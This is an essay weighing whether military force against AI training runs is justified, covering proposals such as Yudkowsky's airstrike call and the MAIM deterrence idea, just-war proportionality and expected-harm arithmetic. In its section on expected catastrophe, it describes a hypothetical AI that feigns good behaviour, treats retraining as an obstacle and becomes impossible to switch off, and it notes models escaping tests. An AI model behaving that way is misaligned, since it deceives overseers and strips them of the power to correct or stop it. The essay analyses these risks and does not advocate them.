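# Whether force against an AI training run should be judged by the catastrophe it might prevent

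## The proposals to use force and the argument that defends them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It often lasts months and uses many thousands of chips, but little is visible from outside except a very large building that draws a lot of electricity. Since 2023, a few writers on AI and national security have argued that states should be ready to stop certain training runs by force, if necessary by bombing the building. They reason that the resulting model might be a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics answer that computing is peaceful and that missiles are a grossly disproportionate response. Defenders reply that the force should be weighed against the catastrophe the run may cause. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about the much older question of what a state may do to people who have not yet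 harmed anyone.

### What a training run is

A model is a file that holds a huge quantity of numbers. Developers start with random numbers, run text through them, measure the error in the output, and shift every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The chips repeat this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a computer program, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers save copies of the numbers as they go, so if the chips were destroyed partway through, the owner would lose hardware and time but not necessarily the work.

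The hardware is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), two researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres so big and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Iran has already attacked data centres, striking Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of its conflict with the United States.

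Legally, a training run is mostly an ordinary business activity. A company usually owns or rents the data centre, and the people inside are civilians such as engineers, electricians and guards. It may also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI research. No treaty in force forbids training a model, whatever its size.

The proposals for force all rest on what a much stronger model might do later. The computing itself harms nobody, though models can do harm during training and testing, because developers in 2026 let them act on real software. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* pointedly remarks that American companies' models keep escaping their tests and attacking third parties. That harm is hacking, which states already handle without missiles.

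### Why some people expect a catastrophe

Loss of control is the outcome in which an AI system pursues ends that no human chose and nobody can stop or correct it. The worry arises because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour, not by writing its aims into it directly. The model ends up with whatever internal tendencies produced well-rewarded behaviour, and these may differ from what the developers intended. When this happens in a weak system, somebody notices and retrains it. But a system much more capable than its makers might recognise retraining as an obstacle to its aims, behave well until it no longer had to, and then be impossible to switch off. On this view, there would be no second attempt, because the people who could learn from the mistake would be dead.

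Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest during what they call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. Human oversight would be weakest when capabilities were rising fastest. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning and has observed that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

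A state races for superintelligence because it expects the system to overpower rival armed forces, and a system that can do that can presumably also overpower the state that built it. The builder, its allies and its enemies would all be in danger, so some people regard a training run in another country as their own government's business. Serious people disagree sharply about how likely any of this is, with estimates ranging from under one per cent to near certainty.

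### Who has proposed or predicted force

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI for over twenty years. In March 2023, he responded in TIME magazine to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause. He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on computing power that would be lowered over the years and a record of every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

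Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and Yudkowsky published a clarification saying that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He was asking governments to risk nuclear retaliation, and he thought they should go ahead even if the other side threatened it. He also argued that if the allies really would strike, a country like Russia must know it beforehand, because he believed that uncertainty about what would trigger force had helped to start both world wars. He noted that this reason for announcing the policy clearly holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger. It is therefore not evidence that the policy is right.

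He conceded that striking a state that never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. His institute has since drafted a treaty that provides for sabotage, seizure or attack, which it calls Protective Actions, and he wrote about lawful force again in a 2026 essay.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion by arguing from the balance between great powers. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that a state nearing superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, whether it keeps control and can dominate them or loses control and endangers everybody, and that the rivals will therefore sabotage the project. Their means range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three call the resulting standoff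 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they want states to turn it into a deliberate system of deterrence.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats the core of the argument for force as a prediction. Its paper *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts from the claim that great powers will fear for their security and will therefore use force. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers that expected to fall behind have sometimes launched preventive wars. Predicting that states will attack does not justify an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja do offer a justification in their later essay. They write that the threat of sabotage "can be a proportionate and justifiable response" to a rival's bid for complete power. They also say disruption would clearly be warranted if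 a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human involvement.

That trigger is much narrower than Yudkowsky's, which is the size of the chip cluster. Hendrycks and Khoja also favour milder means. They want states to follow an escalation ladder that begins with small disruptions to signal alarm, and they want inspection and verification to eventually replace sabotage. A cyberattack that quietly spoils a run may kill nobody. The most severe steps on the ladder are the hardest to justify morally, but deterrence depends on states being willing to take them.

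Jacob Stokes brought the subject to the Washington mainstream in August 2026. He worked on national security in the Obama White House and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with close ties to officials. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at roughly human level across most tasks, exists or soon will, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He says a lagging state could use infiltrators for sabotage or launch a cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). The last option is missiles and bombs, which he says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk" (quoted in TechRadar).

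In its summary, CNAS recommends that the government run an exercise to rehearse the decision and learn when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China on the same subject. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. Headlines presented the proposal as a call to bomb China, but Stokes is asking for preparation, including for strikes before China has AGI, and leaves open whether to carry them out.

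These proposals aim to prevent different things. Yudkowsky fears a system that kills everyone, including the builder's own citizens. Stokes is mostly concerned with China getting ahead. Loss of control is one of five ways he thinks AGI could shift the balance of power, and he sets limits on all five to bring realism to a debate that he thinks "often veers into the fantastical." Hendrycks and his co-authors fear both outcomes. An argument based on a catastrophe for all humanity supports Yudkowsky's proposal most directly. It does very little to justify a strike by a state that only wants to avoid coming second, though a government with that motive would have a strong incentive to talk about extinction.

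### The objection that force does not fit the offence

The mismatch objection is that military force is out of proportion to computing, which is peaceful and harms nobody by itself. Several critics raise it, but they rarely develop it. Global Times, a newspaper that the Chinese Communist Party controls, replied to Stokes in the editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres over how someone might or might not use them in future would be "the height of recklessness." One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that treaties that allow force against a non-member do so when the non-member has attacked first, and that building a data centre is not an attack. In a 2025 reply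 to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American research institute, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," which casts the saboteur as the aggressor.

None of these people states the objection as strongly as it deserves. The fuller objection is that people may use force to stop an attack, and a training run is not one. It is aimed at nobody, its owner has broken no law, and if the engineers switched off the chips tomorrow, nobody would have suffered any harm. For a catastrophe to follow, the run must produce a superintelligence, the developers must fail to notice that its aims have gone wrong, and it must then escape and prove impossible to stop. Any of these steps may not happen. Bombing the site would directly kill whoever is on shift, and if the owner's government has nuclear weapons, it might start a war that kills millions. The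 attacker would therefore be doing a definite wrong to people who have attacked no one, in order to prevent a wrong that is only conjectured.

The description "peaceful now, possibly dangerous later" fits many things besides AI. The Global Times editorial warns of a world in which any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a strategic threat. That worry doesn't depend on who voices it, though the paper has an obvious interest in raising it. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to preserve itself.

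Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and colleagues at RAND mistake self-defence for aggression, because the state that reaches for total dominance is the coercive party and the saboteur is trying to keep a balance. They grant that few governments today see building a superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change, but this is another forecast, and people can come to accept a practice that is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja still need an argument about what makes defensive force justified.

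The terms used here come from just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible. A state that resorts to force must meet all of the following conditions, and on the usual view, easily meeting one does not make up for failing another.

- Just cause: the state faces a wrong or a threat that gives it a reason of the right kind to use force at all.
- Legitimate authority: whoever orders the force has the standing to order it.
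- Right intention: the state acts for the sake of the just cause and does not use it as cover for some other aim.
- Necessity, which older writers call last resort: no less harmful means would avert the threat well enough.
- Proportionality: the harm the force does is not excessive in relation to the harm it averts.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the force has a fair chance of achieving its aim.

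The mismatch objection seems to combine two complaints. One is that a training run is not an attack, which concerns just cause, and the other is that bombing is an excessive response, which concerns proportionality. People who make the objection and people who answer it both tend to conflate the two.

### The anticipated-harm argument

The best available reply is that force should be weighed against the catastrophe the training run may cause, rather than against the run itself. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to stating this when they call the threat of sabotage proportionate, but they don't spell out the steps. A defender needs five premises to get from this reply to the conclusion that a state may strike.

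1. A state should weigh defensive force against the harm that the force averts, not against the conduct that it interrupts.
2. Stopping the run averts more expected harm than it causes.
3. A state may forestall harm this grave before it is imminent.
4. The people whom the strike harms are liable to that harm, or else the state may harm them as the lesser evil.
5. A rule that lets states act on such judgments would not do more harm than good.

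The first premise directly answers the mismatch objection, and an example without computers shows its appeal. Suppose a company is filling a reservoir above a town, behind a dam that independent engineers expect to burst. Filling a reservoir is lawful and peaceful, and nobody at the company wishes the town any harm. The company refuses to stop, so the authorities wreck the inlet gates. To judge whether that was proportionate, it is natural to compare the damage with the threat to the town rather than with the act of running water into a valley. But the example makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect, because engineers have seen many dams fail and know roughly how reliable the warning signs are, while nobody has that experience with superintelligence.

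The second premise relies on expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a vast catastrophe can outweigh a large chance of a limited one. The comparison depends on how much the strike changes expected harm. If the owner can rebuild in a year, or if a second country finishes the same work anyway, the strike averts much less than the whole catastrophe, while any war it starts counts in full against it. People's conclusions can also depend heavily on how likely they think the catastrophe is. One reader of the TIME essay thought that Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like that reader, puts it below 20 per cent.

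The third premise concerns timing. Preemption is force against an attack that is about to happen, while prevention is force against a danger that may arise later. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but a strike on a run that is months from producing anything looks much more like prevention, which has a far worse reputation in both ethics and law. Defenders must explain why the usual requirement to wait for imminent danger should be set aside. They answer that by the time the danger is plainly imminent, it will be too late to do anything about it.

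In the sense of the fourth premise, a person harmed by the bombing is liable if, because of their own conduct, proportionate defensive harm would not wrong them. A chief executive who orders a run after clear warnings might be liable. The night-shift electrician probably isn't, and the residents of a city caught up in a retaliatory exchange certainly aren't. To justify harming people who are not liable, the defender needs a lesser-evil justification, the claim that they may be harmed because the harm averted is very much greater. This requires a larger margin of benefit over harm than the second premise does, since on most accounts a slight net benefit doesn't justify harming innocent people.

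The last premise concerns TechRadar's question about China. Even if the facts would justify one strike, a government can't claim permission to strike for itself alone. It has to consider what happens when every state that has missiles and fears a rival's progress claims the same permission, including states that are mistaken or lying. Rehman and colleagues raise a related danger, that states will attack prematurely based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposals, which would at least bring some order to it.

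Necessity isn't among the five because it depends so heavily on the case. Anyone defending force against a particular run would still have to show that talks, sanctions or quiet sabotage would not have been enough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a less violent alternative for the contest between states, in which the United States makes its AI ecosystem more resilient and does not try to hold back AI progress. That might reduce the fear of coming second, but it's harder to see how it would help against a system that nobody controls.

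Someone who accepts the first premise can no longer raise the mismatch objection as a point about proportionality, but most of the critics' concerns still apply to the other premises. Hartung's complaint about uses that may never happen applies to the second and third. The point that nobody in the building has attacked anyone applies to the fourth, and the fear that any power grid could become a target applies to the fifth.

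## What proportionality compares: the act or the harm averted

Lawyers and philosophers use "proportionality" for several different comparisons, and the mismatch objection is right about some of them. A prison sentence is disproportionate if it is too heavy for the crime. An air raid may be disproportionate because it was far bigger than the attack it answered, or because it did far more damage than stopping that attack required. The first premise of the anticipated-harm argument, that a state should weigh force against the harm it averts, is a natural rule for defence but an odd one for punishment, so the argument depends heavily on whether a strike on a data centre is more like defence or punishment.

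### Three rules that share a name

Punishment is proportionate when it fits a wrong already committed. International lawyers apply a similar rule to countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps, such as suspending a treaty, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Article 51 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the wrong and the rights affected. A wartime reprisal must likewise bear a reasonable relationship to the gravity of the enemy's violation, according to *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a survey of these rules from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war.

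A strike on a training run fails this standard because the run has injured nobody and its owner has broken no treaty, which leaves no wrong for the force to be proportionate to. People who say that missiles are out of proportion to computing seem to have something like this rule in mind, and they would be right if the strike were a punishment. But Yudkowsky and Hendrycks want to stop the run, not to punish anyone.

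Another rule compares the response with the size of the attack, so a navy that loses one patrol boat may sink one patrol boat. Outsiders can easily check whether the rule was followed, and it discourages escalation. But as a rule for defence, it can allow too little force or too much. If fifty soldiers seize an island, it may take five thousand to get it back, and limiting the victim to fifty would let the aggressor choose the scale of the fight. If a country suffers a huge attack that is plainly over, the rule would allow an equally huge reply that defends nobody.

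The remaining rule compares the force used with the force needed to avert the harm. The Lieber Institute's survey treats this as the correct rule for self-defence and calls the demand for equivalence a frequent misinterpretation. A state may use the type and amount of force it needs to repel an armed attack or prevent an imminent one, but it must choose the least harmful feasible option. It may answer a cyberattack with a missile if the missile would be more effective and do less harm. Wilmshurst (2005), in principles published by the think tank Chatham House, reports that most but not all lawyers accept a right to act before an imminent attack begins. Anyone who accepts that right more or less has to accept this rule too, because the response can't be matched to the size of an attack that hasn't happened.

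A limit on unnecessary force is close to what just-war theorists call necessity, but it isn't quite the premise that defenders need, because it leaves open whether averting the harm justified the damage. If the only way to stop a raid on a lighthouse were to flood a province, the flood would be necessary but still monstrous. In *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013), the legal scholar David Kretzmer uses "narrow proportionality" for the missing test, which asks whether the harm that force causes outweighs its benefits to the state using it. He argues that lawyers have paid this test little attention when they discuss the decision to use force, and that it still has a place there. The anticipated-harm argument relies on a version of the test that counts benefits to everyone, since its defenders claim that the catastrophe is bad enough to justify the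 damage.

### Ago's rule and two judgments that seem to contradict it

The classic statement of the defensive rule is in a 1980 report by Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer appointed by the International Law Commission to study state responsibility. Ago thought it was a mistake to look for proportion between the attacker's conduct and the defender's. In his view, a defender may have to do much more than the attacker did, and the response should be measured against the result the defence has to achieve. The Commission's *Summary record of the 1620th meeting* (1980) includes a similar argument from the debate on the report. The speaker said that a defender acts to repel the attack, and that the response can be judged proportionate only by reference to that purpose. He also warned against confusing self-defence with reprisals. The Dutch member, Willem Riphagen, went further, saying that proportionality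 did not arise at all in self-defence against an armed attack, because in practice aggressors often suffer more than they meant to inflict.

Ago did accept that self-defence could not justify answering a small attack with what would really be a new act of aggression.

Two later judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, give more weight to the scale of the provocation. In the early 1980s, the United States mined Nicaragua's harbours and attacked its ports and oil installations. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was aiding rebels. The Court rejected the claim in 1986, holding among other things that the mining and the attacks could not have been proportionate to Nicaragua's aid, whatever its exact scale. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the Court considered a large American naval operation in April 1988, in which US forces destroyed Iranian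 platforms after a mine had damaged an American warship. The mine had not sunk the ship or killed anyone, and the Court held that the operation was not a proportionate response to it.

In both passages, the judges seem to have compared the response with the provocation and found the response too large. Some lawyers think gravity should count in this way. In a report of the Institut de Droit International (2007), an association of international lawyers, James Crawford says the gravity of an attack is particularly relevant to proportionality.

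The facts also fit a reading much closer to Ago's, because in neither case was there much left to repel. In a passage of the Nicaragua judgment reproduced by Cambridge's Squire Law Library, the judges noted that the American measures began to take effect months after El Salvador's government had defeated the rebels' main offensive. In the other case, the mine had already gone off, so the United States could at most deter the next one, and a single mine suggests that this wouldn't have taken a major naval operation. On this reading, the size of the past attack is evidence of how much force the defender still needs. Ago was a judge in the Nicaragua case and voted with the majority to reject the American claim of self-defence. His vote doesn't show that he agreed with all of the majority's reasoning, but it fits the view that the two approaches are compatible.

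If the size of the provocation set the limit, the limit for a training run would be zero. Ago's rule favours those who defend a strike, and the island example shows why it is also the better rule. But he offered it as an account of what a state may do once another state has attacked it. Paul Reuter, the Commission's French member, raised a case much closer to that of a data centre. In his case, a state launches a satellite whose broadcasts stir up unrest in another country, and the second country wants to destroy the satellite in self-defence. Reuter doubted whether the broadcasts could be called an armed attack, and he didn't discuss how much force would be suitable.

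The Court took a similar position in the Nicaragua case. According to the Institut de Droit International, it held that a victim of unlawful acts short of an armed attack may take proportionate countermeasures but may not use force in self-defence. Because countermeasures may respond only to wrongs already done, a training run gives them nothing to respond to.

### Which goods and harms count

In ethics, the question is wider than whether an attack has occurred. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka asks which effects belong on each side of the comparison. He thinks that not every good effect can count. If a war happened to end a global recession or speed up scientific research, those real benefits couldn't help to justify killing people.

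Hurka argues that only the goods contained in a war's just causes count. Following Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim, he distinguishes two kinds of just cause. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide, can justify resorting to war on its own. A contributing cause can't justify war alone, but it adds weight once a sufficient cause exists. He thinks most people would say that a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of women would have been wrong. But once the Taliban had harboured terrorists who attacked the United States, the benefit to Afghan women counted in the war's favour.

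One part of this account helps defenders of a strike. Hurka puts no limit on how remote a relevant good may be, so preventing wars a century from now counts in full, even if it depends on other people making good decisions along the way. Preventing a catastrophe can therefore count even if the catastrophe is several steps removed from a training run.

Hurka's account of harms is much less helpful to those who defend a strike on a data centre. He thinks that harms of every kind count, including economic losses and setbacks to research, even though economic gains and advances in research would not count as benefits. The harms of a strike would therefore include the deaths, the loss of services to the data centre's ordinary customers, and the loss of whatever good the model might have done.

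It is harder to say whether a retaliatory war should count as part of the harm done by the attack, because another government would have chosen to start it. Hurka leaves open how far other people's wrongful choices reduce the responsibility of the side that acted first, but he rejects the view that they remove it completely. On that view, NATO could have gone to war over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, knowing that a nuclear war would follow, and blamed Moscow for all of it. A government that bombed another country's data centre would have a weaker case than NATO for shifting the blame, because it isn't clear that retaliation would be wrong.

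The benefit also depends on what would have happened without the strike. Hurka compares war with doing nothing. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argues that the baseline needs a moral qualifier. If a state bombed a rival's training run while its own companies carried out similar ones, it would be strange to give that state full credit for averting a danger it was also helping to create. This is one reason to want some kind of moral qualifier here.

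Hurka doesn't say whether preventing an accident is a relevant good, and his examples support different answers. Suppose a country shuts off its own oil exports and causes a recession elsewhere. He thinks preventing this harm is neither a sufficient nor a contributing just cause for war, because the country is exercising its legal rights. But if Iraq had occupied Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and stopped their oil production, preventing the economic harm would have counted, because an unjust act would have caused it. By the same reasoning, a catastrophe that results from training a model would seem not to count at all, however large, since training is lawful.

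That seems too quick. A state has a right to keep its oil but no comparable right to kill foreigners by mistake. Hurka also favours the view that just causes ultimately protect the rights of individuals, and he accepts that a state can give others a just cause merely by allowing deadly attacks on their citizens. One could reasonably extend his view to count preventing an accident as a just cause when the people creating the danger are reckless. The extension would be much more doubtful if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

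Even then, preventing the accident might be only a contributing cause for using force. Hurka notes that if disarming an enemy is only a contributing cause, the possibility that it will use its weapons aggressively in future isn't enough to justify attacking it. On this view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The developers of a dangerous model may not even intend to harm anyone.

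### A button, a pathogen and a shed of chemicals

Simpler cases help show how much the innocence of the act matters. Suppose a man reaches for what he thinks is a light switch, but it is wired to a bomb beneath a nursery. A bystander has no time to warn him and can stop him only by knocking him down, which will break his arm. Breaking someone's arm for turning on a light would be far too much, but it is clearly proportionate here. If the switch would only set off a firecracker, the bystander should let him press it. If the man knew about the bomb and wanted to kill the children, breaking his arm would still be proportionate. In all three versions, how much force is proportionate depends on the harm averted.

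The answer changes if the bystander can stop him only by shooting him. Most people think someone may shoot a would-be murderer to save even one child. It's much less obvious that someone may shoot an innocent man to save one child, though more people would accept it if forty children were in the building. Philosophers disagree about whether the innocent man is liable to be killed, and those who think he isn't will want more lives at stake before anyone shoots. So innocence can affect how much force is justified as well as whether any is, at least when the force is severe.

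Hurka's discussion of a thief supports this. The thief threatens to kill his victim unless the victim hands over a dollar. A victim who pays will lose only the dollar, but Hurka thinks the threat still increases the force the victim may use, perhaps enough to permit breaking the thief's arm. If so, the first premise is slightly too simple, because the wrongfulness of the conduct justifies some force beyond what the harm to the victim would justify. The man at the light switch has threatened nobody, so the bystander may not use extra force for that reason. With forty lives at stake, or eight billion, the extra force allowed for wrongfulness is unlikely to decide how much force is proportionate.

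Consider a laboratory that is growing a lethal pathogen to make a vaccine. Unlike the man at the switch, the scientists know what they are handling. If the seals have failed and the staff refuse to shut the building, their good intentions don't reduce the force that the authorities may use to contain the leak. The loss of the vaccine does count among the harms of destroying the laboratory, because people who would have received it will go without. This is a better way to make the critics' point about peaceful computing. Destroying a training run that might lead to new medicines does more harm than destroying one that is good only for designing weapons, even if the two are equally dangerous.

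While the seals hold, though, the authorities aren't justified in storming the building. They can inspect it, demand better equipment or withdraw its licence. A leak would do just as much harm as before, so the size of the harm can't be what makes force permissible.

Suppose a man keeps drums of an unknown substance in his shed. They may be harmless, or they may explode and kill the family next door. If the family knew that the drums would explode that night and the man refused to move them, they could break down the door and flood the shed, and they would not have to use less water because he was ignorant of chemistry. If they know only that an explosion is possible, they are probably not permitted to break in at all. Almost everybody owns something that could kill a neighbour, such as a car or a gas boiler, so if a possible disaster were enough to justify breaking in, everyone would be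 free to break into everyone else's property.

That might change if, for example, the man had ignored warnings from a fire inspector, or had bought more drums and refused to let anyone test them. These facts concern both his conduct and the probability of an explosion, and they bear mainly on whether the family may act. Once it may, the destruction an explosion would cause is a much better guide to how much force is proportionate than the ordinary act of storing drums.

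A training run is more like the shed than the light switch. In the light switch example, we assume that the bomb is real and that flipping the switch will set it off, but people dispute the corresponding claims about superintelligence.

### Proportionality without a just cause

A critic can therefore accept the first premise, with the small correction for wrongful conduct, and reply that it establishes very little, because a large averted harm may satisfy proportionality without supplying a just cause. Hurka (2012), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, points out that the traditional theory can condemn a war fought without a just cause even when every alternative would turn out worse. Huntsman (2018), in *Just Strike*, draws a similar distinction in a guide for military commanders. Before striking first, a commander must justifiably believe that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, that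 the last opportunity to stop the attack is close, and that the strike is part of a proportionate strategy. Engineers training a model are not poised to attack anybody in the ordinary sense.

The difficulty is worse on Hurka's account. If only the goods in a just cause count, a defender of the strike can't first establish that it is proportionate and then look for a just cause. Until there is a just cause, no benefits count and any damage is excessive. The defender could instead adopt the view that Hurka attributes to James Turner Johnson, on which the total good of a war must outweigh the total evil. The averted catastrophe would then count from the start, but the defender would still have to show a just cause, which Johnson's view keeps as a separate condition.

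In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), McMahan proposes that a just cause exists only when the people it is necessary to attack are potentially liable. But in *Just Cause for War*, he says that he means more by a just war than a morally justified one. A strike could therefore lack a just cause in his sense and still be the lesser evil. Anyone who defended a strike this way would have to stop calling it self-defence and meet the stricter test for a lesser evil.

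The most promising reply is that the developers may already be doing something wrong. If a training run carries a serious chance of killing everyone, the people in charge wrong billions of others by exposing them to that chance without their agreement, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A state would then have a present wrong to respond to, much as the man with the shed already wrongs his neighbours once he knows that the drums are likely to explode. But driving a car also exposes strangers to a small risk of death, and nobody thinks this entitles them to wreck the car. Whether a training run is more like driving or keeping the drums depends on how large the risk is. The probability of catastrophe therefore affects both whether there is a just cause and how much harm the strike would avert.

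## Weighing a strike by expected harm

The second premise of the anticipated-harm argument is that stopping the run averts more expected harm than it causes. A strike lowers the probability of a catastrophe by some amount, possibly a very small one, and it also brings some risk of war. Comparing a bombed building with a dead planet makes the strike look obviously worthwhile because it ignores both of these facts. A little arithmetic shows which of these quantities matter most, even though nobody knows their true values.

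### The sum

Call the number of deaths in the catastrophe N, and let r be the amount by which the strike lowers the catastrophe's probability. The strike kills c people directly. It also has a probability q of leading to a nuclear war, which would kill M people. On average, the strike then saves r × N lives and costs c + q × M, so it passes only if

rN > c + qM

Both probabilities measure the change a strike makes. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent, r is 0.2 per cent. Likewise, q is only the extra risk of war from the strike, since a race to build superintelligence might lead to war anyway.

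All the figures below are illustrative and based on a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, and a strike that would itself kill 200.

| Case | Risk of nuclear war (q) | Deaths in that war (M) | Expected deaths from the strike | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 200 | about 1 in 40 million |
| 2 | 1% | 1 billion | about 10 million | about 0.12% |
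| 3 | 5% | 5 billion | about 250 million | about 3% |

The first case helps explain why people who fear extinction find the mismatch objection so weak. If there were no risk of war, a strike would only have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 40 million to be justified on expected harm, and even many sceptics might grant that it would. But a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills a billion people makes the required reduction about 50,000 times larger, and the 200 deaths at the site then have almost no effect on the calculation.

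Whether a strike clears these thresholds depends on r, which has several parts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes the catastrophe, and that this run carries a tenth of that risk, or 1 per cent. Suppose also that the strike has a one-in-five chance of removing the run's share for good. Then r is 0.2 per cent, and the strike saves 16.4 million lives on average. That clears the threshold in the second case but falls far short in the third. Two governments that agree on everything about AI could therefore still disagree about the strike if they disagree about how the other side's generals would respond.

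### Why r is not the probability of catastrophe

An estimated 10 per cent chance of catastrophe does not by itself meet the 3 per cent threshold, because the estimate covers every developer in the world and bombing one data centre leaves the others at work.

A higher overall risk can make a single strike less useful. If ten separate projects each have a 1 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent, and permanently removing one project lowers it by about 0.9 percentage points. If each project has a 50 per cent chance instead, the total is about 99.9 per cent, and removing one lowers it by only about 0.1 points, because one of the other nine would almost certainly cause the catastrophe anyway. Removing one project achieves even less if they would all fail for the same reason, such as that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

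So a deep pessimist has a surprisingly weak argument for an isolated strike. The argument is much stronger if the strike enforces a worldwide ban, as Yudkowsky proposed. Once everyone else has stopped, the one remaining run carries nearly all the risk. If that risk is still 10 per cent and the strike has an even chance of removing it permanently, r is 5 per cent, which passes even the third case.

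The owner can also recover by rebuilding the destroyed data centre, moving the training elsewhere or putting the next site underground, as Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If the country is adding chips quickly, the setback can be brief. For example, if its stock of AI chips doubles every year and its suppliers keep delivering, an attack that destroys nine-tenths of the stock sets it back by about eleven months. The attacker could also target the chip factories, but this would mean bombing a third party, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

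A delay still has value if researchers use the time to make the run safer. If two extra years let them cut its risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, r is 0.2 per cent, as in the worked example. But the attack might also lead the owner to rebuild in secret under military command, with less patience for safety testing, or let a more careless developer take the lead. Either outcome could make r negative, and the strike would then fail the test however few people it killed.

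It also matters which danger the attacker wants to avert. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending deterrence by sabotage, says that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft might satisfy a government that fears domination, but it probably increases the risk of loss of control, since two states would then have the dangerous model.

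### What the strikes in the Gulf damaged

The figure for c leaves out people who are nowhere near the building but depend on it. The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 give some idea of what can happen to them. The targets belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other businesses. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

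Mobile apps and phone services at several large Emirati banks failed at around the same time. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said it was unclear whether the damage at AWS had caused this. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*, a later and less direct account, goes further, describing millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi who could not pay for a taxi or check a bank balance. The safest source is probably a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, which cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the outages affected some banking operations.

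Some of the damage was permanent. A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, and in September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data for good. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the April failure because AWS had advised them to after the first failure. A warning before a strike might therefore spare bystanders much harm, but it would also give the owner of a dangerous model time to copy it.

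Harm of this kind should count against a strike, although it rarely changes the outcome of the calculation. Suppose an outage disabled hospitals and killed 20,000 people (an invented figure). With no risk of war, the break-even r would rise from 1 in 40 million to about 1 in 400,000, but in the other two cases it would hardly change. Fewer people would depend on a site used only for training than on a commercial cloud. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) notes that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians, so the owner's government may share the blame for harm to bystanders.

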